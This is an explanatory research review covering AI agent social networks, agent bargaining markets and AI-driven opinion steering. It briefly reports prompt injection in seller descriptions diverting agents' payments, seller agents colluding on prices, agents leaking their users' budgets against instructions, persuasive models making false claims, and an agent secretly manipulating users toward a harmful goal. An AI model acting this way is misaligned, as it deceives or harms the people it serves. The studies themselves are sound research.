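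The studies differ widely on reciprocity, the fraction of links that run in both directions. On Moltbook, Price and colleagues found about 1% and Holtz found 19.7%, so most links ran one way in both datasets. Holtz cited figures of 30% to 70% for some human networks. Price and colleagues could collect only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post, so their data left out replies from a post's author to commenters. Holtz's data included about 8,000 replies to comments, and about 6,900 pairs of agents in it had replied to each other. The missing replies could explain most of the difference between the two Moltbook figures.

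### Why some accounts drew so much attention

Arriving early seemed to help a lot. In Price and colleagues' data, the first quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter received 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1, a smaller gap that is less affected by a few very popular accounts. The early accounts also had more time to collect votes, and they may have had more skilful owners or help from the platform. Price and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as consistent with preferential attachment and do not claim to have shown the cause.

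They suggest several possible reasons why such inequality appeared within days. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to those who are popular. The site displays vote counts and trending posts, and agents can react to these much faster than people. Developers also train models to be agreeable, so agents may rarely challenge those that are already popular. The data don't show which of these explanations are correct, and only the first and last concern the agents themselves. The platform's owner chose to have a trending feed and could change it.

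The platform may also have contributed more directly. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed 11,874 agents for thirty days and found that the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement. The account of Moltbook's creator on X, the social network, was linked to 2,328 of the agents, a fifth of the total, including the ten whose posts drew the most discussion. No other X account was linked to more than four agents.

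Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the creator set up many agents to maintain and test the site. They do not show that he directed what the ten wrote. But if the most prominent agents did belong to him, their success is poor evidence that hubs arise without planning.

Groups of accounts may also have been able to make posts artificially prominent. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for posts on which at least five agents had acted within ten minutes. In periodic snapshots of the site's feeds, these posts appeared 243% more often than similar posts without such a burst, and 105% more often after the researchers excluded accounts with known links to the platform. The bursts may not have caused the extra visibility, since a good post might attract both quick comments and a high ranking.

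### Evidence against lasting leaders

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached a different conclusion from much the same forum, finding that influence on Moltbook was transient. They built a separate network for each day and scored every agent by PageRank, which gives an agent more credit for attention from others who themselves receive attention. The share of the total score held by the top ten agents dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day.

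Part of the disagreement comes from counting a fixed number of leaders in a growing forum. In Barabási and Albert's model, attention is equally unequal among 100 members and among 10,000, but the ten earliest members receive 53% of incoming links in the smaller network and about 6% in the larger one. Price and colleagues also calculated PageRank, and their results fit this pattern. Their highest-scoring agent had about 80 times the average score but only 0.6% of the total. A falling top-ten share is therefore compatible with the high inequality that the other studies found.

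The turnover among leaders is a more substantial finding, and it does not show up in totals for a whole period. If a different one of a forum's 10,000 accounts received all the upvotes on each of twelve days, the twelve-day totals would have a Gini coefficient of 0.999, although no account had led for two days running. Moltbook was probably somewhere between this and a fixed hierarchy. Three of the ten most discussed agents in Mukherjee and colleagues' data owed their place to a single post, which looks more like a lucky hit than lasting authority. However, Li and colleagues' method may exaggerate the turnover. They identified each day's leaders by finding the largest gap between one score and the next, so when several agents have similar scores, a small change can alter who counts as a leader.

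Few accounts stayed long enough to build authority. Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last action. The median is low partly because 46% of accounts acted only once, and accounts that joined near the end of the twelve days had little time to act again. Still, only 24% remained active for a day or more.

### Whether the hubs changed anything

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents responded to each other. They took an agent's posts in batches of ten and found that the next batch was no more like the previous batch's most upvoted posts than its least upvoted ones. Randomly shuffling the votes gave almost the same result. Agents also did not go on to write posts that resembled those they had commented on. When the researchers asked on the forum who its influential members were, the answers did not agree and sometimes named members who did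 not exist.

Agents did react to one another in a more limited way. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a comment in a busy thread often preceded dozens more on the same post, though some of those would probably have appeared anyway. A hub on Moltbook could perhaps start a burst of activity, but there is no sign that it could change what other agents said.

In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment, by contrast, central agents changed other agents' answers. Those agents shared a task and needed information from one another. Li and colleagues think an agent's posts on Moltbook mostly reflected its underlying model and its owner's instructions. A hub among AI agents may therefore gain influence only where owners have set up their agents to rely on others, as a company might with a team of agents that divide up a project.

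### People behind the agents

It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from AI agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report on a security flaw, which also indicated that the site had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person operated an account. More than half of all posts appeared in six hours of the day, peaking in the European afternoon and American morning. AI agents don't need to sleep, so this pattern suggests that people were often prompting them. Hou and Ji conclude that Moltbook is best understood as a hybrid of people and AI systems, whose structure partly reflects what the agents' owners asked for and what the platform allowed.

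These studies cover overlapping weeks on a single site, mostly during a burst of publicity, and all relied on what its public interface returned. They are therefore not independent tests, since a pattern caused by the site's ranking rules would appear in all of them.

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) studied a later and much smaller sample in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. They wanted 10,000 posts but could obtain only 3,050 because of limits on access. Followers were still concentrated on a few agents. An agent's follower count correlated more closely with its reputation score on the site (0.43) than with how often it had posted (0.25). The comment network was also still largely one-way. The published statistics imply about 380 agents, which form 366 separate groups if all members of a group must be able to reach one another by following comments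 in the direction they were made.

Meta had acquired Moltbook by the time of that study. The purchase gave one of the world's largest social media companies control of the forum's feeds and rules, whether or not any agent had become a lasting hub.

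## A market experiment with stronger and weaker AI agents

Prices measure an agent's benefit to its owner more directly than prominence on Moltbook, where it was hard to tell whether being prominent helped the owner. If the same bicycle sells for more through one agent than through another, the difference is what the better agent was worth to the seller.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market of this kind. The company, which develops the Claude models, ran the market for a week in December 2025 with 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers went into the system prompt of that employee's agent. Each employee had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought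 and sold. The agents then took turns, in random order, to list items, make offers and close deals on the office messaging system. They never consulted the employees they represented, even before agreeing to a sale.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus run would be carried out, and participants did not learn which run it was until they had completed a survey. In that run, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants then brought in their belongings and exchanged them, and one man found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

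### What the stronger model was worth

In the two mixed runs, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average participant completed between five and six per run.

Opus also got better prices. Forty-four items sold through Opus in one mixed run and through Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Using all 782 deals from the four runs, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20. These price differences between the models are statistically significant, but they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

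Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 attributed to the buyer's model in the estimate above, so much of it probably reflects differences in what the two groups bought.

Some differences could be due to chance. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

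The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let participants choose their own instructions. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that found that prompting had an effect. Anthropic tested the question again in a more controlled follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more, but agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

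### What the participants noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. People were about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred what they ended up with in the Opus run and 11 preferred what they ended up with in the Haiku run.

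*Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, an article in The Decoder, claims in its headline that the losers don't notice. The survey supports this only in part. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be significant. The actual split of 17 to 11 is compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a strong preference for Opus. People may also rank a bundle by how much they like the things in it, regardless of what they paid. The fairness ratings are better evidence. Participants rated the two models' deals almost identically, even though they had already seen the results of all four runs and so had far more to compare than an ordinary user would.

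People cannot correct a disadvantage they do not notice. Customers who know a product is bad can complain, ask for a refund or switch to another. The owner of the folding bike would do none of these if she saw only the $38, because she would not know that another agent could have got $65. She would also have no reason to pay more for a better agent. Akerlof's problem could then arise in the market for agents, because a developer cannot charge extra for quality that buyers cannot recognise.

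She would learn slowly from experience. Participants in the real run averaged 5.4 deals each, while Anthropic used 782 deals to estimate the price gap. A merchant with thousands of sales could measure how well its agent performs, and so could the company that runs the market. This is ordinary informational asymmetry rather than Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding, because anyone who saw both prices would understand the difference at once. A consumer organisation could therefore help people a lot by having different agents trade the same goods and publishing the prices.

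### Limits of the experiment

The participants were volunteers employed by the company that makes the agents, and they traded with colleagues. They also had little at stake, since a loss of about $2.50 on each of five deals comes to less than $13, which many people would not notice. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

The models are also old by now, and the gap between current ones could be larger or smaller. Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden* reports on a later Anthropic project in which models traded against recorded orders from the game EVE Online. Over nine two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 averaged a return of 43%, compared with about 4% for the older Opus 4.6. The models could not bargain over recorded orders, so this tested trading, not negotiation,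 but it suggests that a newer model can be worth much more than a few dollars per item.

Project Deal did not measure repeated trading either. Over months, people might abandon agents that served them badly, or learn to set firmer limits. Or the winners might spend their gains on better agents, which would increase their advantage. The experiment shows that a stronger agent gives people an advantage in one round of trading, but showing that inequality grows would require evidence from many rounds.

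### Other experiments on unequal bargainers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The researchers told both sides the retail price. They told only the seller the estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer its budget, which they set at five levels.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every relevant pair of models had completed. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When one of three weaker models replaced it as the seller, the price fell by about 9.5% on average, and by 14% in the worst case. When a weaker model replaced it as the buyer, the price rose by only 1% to 2%. A seller's costs do not fall with the price, so profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does. If the goods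 cost 80% of the usual price, a 9.5% price cut removes nearly half of the profit.

In Project Deal, by contrast, a stronger model was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller. The two designs differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

The weaker models also made mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the nine, went over its budget as a buyer in about 12% of cases, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1. Some agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. An agent that reveals its budget gives the seller an informational advantage over the agent's own user.

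*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, similarly finds that capability affects how much of the possible gain agents achieve and how reliably they avoid contracts that leave their own side worse off. Better agents can therefore benefit both sides, as well as moving money from one to the other. However, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) tested leading models in simple bargaining games and found exploitative patterns linked to biases that have persisted as models have improved.

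### A marketplace that rewards the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied how a market's design affects what agents achieve in it. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the offers it received. The researchers scored each purchase by whether it met all the customer's requirements and how little it cost.

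When the search function supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary text search, every model did worse. Longer lists of results also reduced customers' total benefit, which fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of results rose from 3 to 100.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third, which Bansal and colleagues estimated gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business therefore gains more by replying faster than by offering a better meal. The market's owner gains even more, because delaying one restaurant's messages by a few seconds could send most of its customers to a rival.

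Stronger models were better at resisting fraud. Some businesses in the simulation used their descriptions to claim false awards or to give the customer's agent hidden commands (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while hidden commands often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But Sonnet 4.5 also had one of the strongest preferences for first offers, so a model that resists dishonest sellers could still be easy for a marketplace to steer. As in Project Deal, the agents could not learn from earlier rounds.

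### If everyone had a strong agent

Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. According to 凤凰网, she thinks capable models could bargain expertly for people who lack the time to learn how or the money to hire someone. But if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources, she adds, they could entrench existing advantages. Access depends both on price and on developers, who can restrict who may use their strongest models.

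Project Deal's estimates suggest that equal access to the stronger model would cancel most of its price advantage. Replacing a seller's Haiku agent with Opus raises the price by $2.68, and replacing the buyer's as well lowers it by $2.45, so the average price would rise by only 23 cents if everyone upgraded. People would also be less exposed to weak agents' mistakes.

Equally strong agents can still know different amounts about their users. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted in 61% of cases which of two books its user would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented. Users who want better deals therefore have good reason to tell their agents more, which also gives the operator more information about them.

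Equal agents can also hurt customers by cooperating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight seller agents that all had the same costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

The largest remaining advantage would belong to whoever runs the marketplace, especially if the same company supplies the agents. In Project Deal, Anthropic supplied every agent, ran the channel and interviewed people about what they would pay or accept. Suppose a seller would take $40 for a bike and a buyer would pay $80. Both agents may be equally skilful, but a company that knows both figures and writes both agents' instructions can decide how the buyer and seller split the $40 difference, or take most of it as a fee.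 Anthropic used its position for research, but a commercial marketplace would have a motive to profit from the same position.

A company with good intentions could also influence prices. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is working on norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. If one company's models bargained on both sides of most deals, these norms would affect how people across a whole market divide the gains. In Project Swap, some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Many users would approve of this, but a loyal assistant in Aguirre and colleagues' sense would need to know that its own user approves.

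Market rules can make bargaining skill less important. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and considers auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them, so a cleverer agent gains little. But the auctioneer sees every bid and can use that information to cheat. If the top two bids are $65 and $40, the winner should pay $40, but an auctioneer who invents a bid of $64 can charge the winner $24 more.

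Wider access to strong agents would therefore narrow the gap between users but leave the marketplace's owner with much of its power. None of these experiments gave buyers and sellers a rival market to use, so they cannot show how much an owner could take.

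## Experiments on steering opinion through a shared AI system

The operator of a popular AI assistant may be able to influence what people believe. Researchers have measured how much one conversation or one edited paragraph can change a person's opinion, but they know much less about what happens to a whole population that uses the same system for years.

### Conversations designed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, discussed an issue with one of 19 models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told each model which stance to argue for, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved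 opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

The sources of this persuasive power affect who could have it, which matters for centralised control. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size, released less than a year apart, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also had a small open-weight model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o.

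A group with little money could therefore run a very persuasive system, but it would still need a way to choose the replies. The researchers trained their selection method on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions. The operator of a popular assistant could collect such data more easily than anyone else.

Giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases nine facts such as age and party, increased their persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. This counts against the idea that personal data about users gives an operator a large advantage in political persuasion, though Dorri and Zwick had in mind years of conversations, which is far more data than these models had.

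Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to present facts and evidence. This made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible, but also less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when it was told to present facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent information produced more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

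Studies disagree somewhat about how much the conversation itself adds to persuasion. In the same trials, chatting with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring made AI messages clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

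A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and the ordinary people by 4.7.

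The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

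AI persuasion also affected how much money people donated. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects fade with time. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the later study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. An operator that wanted to maintain a shift in opinion would therefore probably have to repeat its persuasion.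 It could do so with people who use an assistant every day, but these trials do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people start to ignore them.

An AI model also changed the opinions of people who knew it would try to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About a third of the change in opinion remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Because participants knew the AI's aim, the effect in a real campaign could be different (Nature Asia, 2025).

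### Influence without an instruction to persuade

An operator could also steer opinion less obviously, by giving a model a stance without telling it to persuade anyone. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on feminism with 616 people in the UK, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain a stance if it was tenable, but not to persuade anyone. Opinions moved towards the model's stance, and moved further when that stance was pro-feminist. They also moved in the pro-feminist direction when the model had no assigned stance. An operator may therefore find it easier to push opinion the way its model already leans.

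*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of ordinary conversations. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with models from six companies, again without the models being told to persuade. The researchers compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced information, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Opinions tended to change in the same direction in both. This would be expected if the models mostly gave people relevant information, but it doesn't prove that they did.

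The six models had very similar effects, with no significant overall differences between them. Switching from one assistant to another would therefore do little to reduce its influence on a user's opinions, at least on these issues. The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the AI conversations did.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

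A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

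Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, confirmed this in two autocomplete experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and most participants did not notice the bias. Particle.news' report on the published version, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the change at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, roughly as large as the effect of a conversation with a model that is trying to persuade.

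Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested three ordinary models rather than models that researchers had deliberately slanted. In their main study, 1,501 people each wrote paragraphs about political proposals, and a model produced its own version from the writer's rating, notes or full text. The writers could edit the model's version until it matched their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred the model's version to their own.

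Readers who did not know whether AI had helped with a text judged the writers' opinions to be more extreme when it had (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and the writers to be more confident (by 7.8 points). Most writers said they would not want to seem more extreme. Their approval of the text is therefore weak evidence that it expressed what they thought, and they would probably also approve text to which an operator had added a mild slant. The AI paragraphs also moved readers' own opinions 2.9 points further than the human versions did where the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writers, but there was no significant difference where it had changed them little.

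Telling the models to preserve the writer's stance did not help. Röttger and colleagues then had a model write several versions and automatically selected the one likely to distort the stance least. This cut the added extremity by 54.6%, but writers preferred the AI's text in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. An operator that used this method might therefore lose users to competitors that didn't.

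### An invisible neighbour

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied what could happen when the same AI edits messages throughout a social network. They first asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

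The models still shifted opinions in a consistent direction on nearly every topic. For example, one of Google's open-weight Gemma models made the posts it improved more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. This differs from the added extremity that Röttger and colleagues found. If editing only made every post more emphatic, supporters' posts would become more favourable and opponents' posts less favourable, and the two shifts would roughly cancel out in the average.

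Some of the slant may not be political. The Gemma model moved posts in favour of every topic in the improvement task except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It may just make posts sound more positive. No human readers checked the scores. An operator could still control at least part of the slant, because adding a conservative viewpoint to the system prompt weakened the slant in favour of abortion and sometimes reversed it.

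To estimate the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, they form a new opinion by averaging their starting opinion, which has weight λ (their stubbornness), with the opinions they see other people express, which have weight 1 − λ. The AI changes an expressed opinion from *x* to

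*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion towards which the AI pulls and 1 − *m* is how far it moves each message in that direction.

Suppose that everyone starts at 0.5 and has a stubbornness of 0.2, and that the AI moves each message a tenth of the way to 1. A message that expresses 0.5 then appears to express 0.55, so one edit shifts it by 0.05. After the first round, everyone's opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54. In the next round, people write messages that express 0.54, the AI changes them to 0.586, and opinion rises to about 0.569. It stops rising at the value that reproduces itself:

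*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1), which gives *x* = 0.18/0.28 ≈ 0.64.

The total shift is about 0.14, nearly three times the effect of a single edit. The AI behaves like an extra neighbour of everyone in the network who never changes their mind. When all members are equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the total shift equals the effect of one edit on the starting opinions multiplied by

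(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

In the example, this is 0.8/0.28, or about 2.9. If people put half the weight on their starting opinions, it falls to about 0.91, so the network slightly weakens the AI's influence. If they put almost no weight on their starting opinions, opinion ends up close to 1 however gently the AI edits. The AI's influence therefore depends heavily on stubbornness, which is hard to measure in a real population.

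The researchers also simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the slants they had measured in the Gemma model. When 60% of users let the AI edit all their posts, average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. That was the largest ratio in a range of settings, and a ratio can be high simply because the initial bias was small. The researchers assumed that readers take edited posts at face value.

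Nobody has measured this amplification on a real platform. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a button that improved users' posts, but it has since dropped the feature.

### The audit of "Explain this post"

X has an "Explain this post" button, which prompts its AI system, Grok, to give context on a post. X publishes the instructions Grok receives, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used them to reproduce the feature for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. They ran it five times on each post and collected 1,170 claims, which another AI model classified by stance.

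For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

They then removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions to Grok in turn. Only one, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", had a significant effect on the slant. Including it widened the gap in support by 20 percentage points, and without it there was no significant slant in either direction. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen this result.

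The audit covers one topic and a small number of posts from 2016, and it did not measure whether readers changed their minds. It shows that an operator can alter the balance of a feature by changing one sentence in its instructions, either on its own initiative or at a government's request. Outsiders could trace the cause only because X had published the instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European law would prevent such a slant, because the text need not be false or illegal.

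### Why a controller might want a divided public

The AI in this model always pulls towards the same opinion, but a government or party that could steer opinion cheaply might prefer something else. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for one of two policies and can pay to change people's minds. The elite knows which policy it wants today but not which one it will want next year. Changing many minds costs disproportionately more than changing a few.

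Suppose the cost of shifting public opinion is the square of the shift in percentage points. If 80% of the public supports the first policy and the elite comes to want the second, it has to shift opinion by 30 points to reach an even split, at a cost of 900. Starting from 55%, it has to shift opinion by only 5 points, at a cost of 25. A divided public therefore makes it less costly for the elite to switch policies if its preferences change. Kunievsky proves that whenever a single elite changes public opinion, it moves opinion closer to an even split. The elite may leave a strong consensus alone because breaking it would cost too much, but cheaper persuasion makes that less likely and speeds up the division.

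This result is less clear-cut when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because an evenly divided public is also easy for the rival to win over. Each elite then has some reason to build a majority large enough to be hard for the other to overturn, a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region. Easier persuasion can then make the public either more divided or more united, depending partly on where opinion starts.

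The model is not based on data, and it leaves out journalists, courts and citizens who resent being manipulated. It also measures division only by how evenly people split and ignores how much the two sides dislike each other. Still, it is a good reason not to treat lively disagreement as proof that nobody is in control. When opinion is almost evenly split, an effect as small as the 1.9 points that remained after several months could decide the result.

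### Warnings and disclosures

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a model that tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for did not significantly increase this effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

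Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed disclosures. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an AI agent that secretly pursued a harmful objective. Some used an interface called DISARM, which pointed out manipulative tactics such as flattery or false urgency during the conversation and named the hidden incentive they might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the agent's objective than those of participants without DISARM.

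In interviews about an early version of DISARM, people used the short disclosure labels next to the agent's messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel at the side. Outside an experiment, the operator usually designs both the assistant and its interface. An operator that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to install DISARM, so someone else, such as a browser maker, would have to provide the disclosures, or a law would have to require them.

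Warnings have been much less effective with writing assistants. Particle.news reports that they did not meaningfully reduce the effect of biased autocomplete. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers who had read that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme edited the AI's text no more often than other writers did, and liked it just as much. This may be because people can discount an argument when they know someone is trying to persuade them, but come to see a paragraph they helped write as their own. If so, biased writing help would be harder to defend against than open persuasion.

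Warnings can also reduce the benefits of accurate AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, using arguments for the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A politician who called every assistant biased could therefore make supporters harder to correct as well as harder to manipulate.

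### From paid studies to ordinary life

Participants in these studies were paid to take part, and no rival campaign competed for their attention during the conversation. In the 2026 study, a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues think such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and many people avoid political discussion altogether.

If one voter in ten had a conversation like those in the study, the immediate effect of 12.9 points would raise average opinion across the electorate by about 1.3 points, and less than 0.2 points would remain after several months. The number of people an AI system reaches can therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. A mildly slanted assistant with a hundred million users could have more influence than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use, so a concentration of attention matters even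 if it does not amount to control.

Rival sources weaken the effect in the opinion model too. If people in the earlier example also gave a weight of 0.3 to newspapers whose position stayed at 0.5, leaving 0.5 for what they saw on the network, the total shift would fall from 0.14 to about 0.045. If there were instead a rival AI system that edited a quarter of the messages, spread evenly across the network, and pulled them towards 0 with the same strength, the shift would be half as large. If the two systems edited equal shares of the messages, their effects would cancel out.

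This protection works only if rival models slant opinion in different directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar slants, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. Competition is therefore a better defence against one operator's deliberate steering than against a slant that all the leading models share.

Rival campaigns may also depend on the same operator. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a contest use the best models, the companies supplying them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A campaign would easily notice if a model refused to argue for its side, but it would have to test the model on thousands of voters to be sure that it argued slightly less well for that side.

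## Who runs the leading models and what outsiders can see

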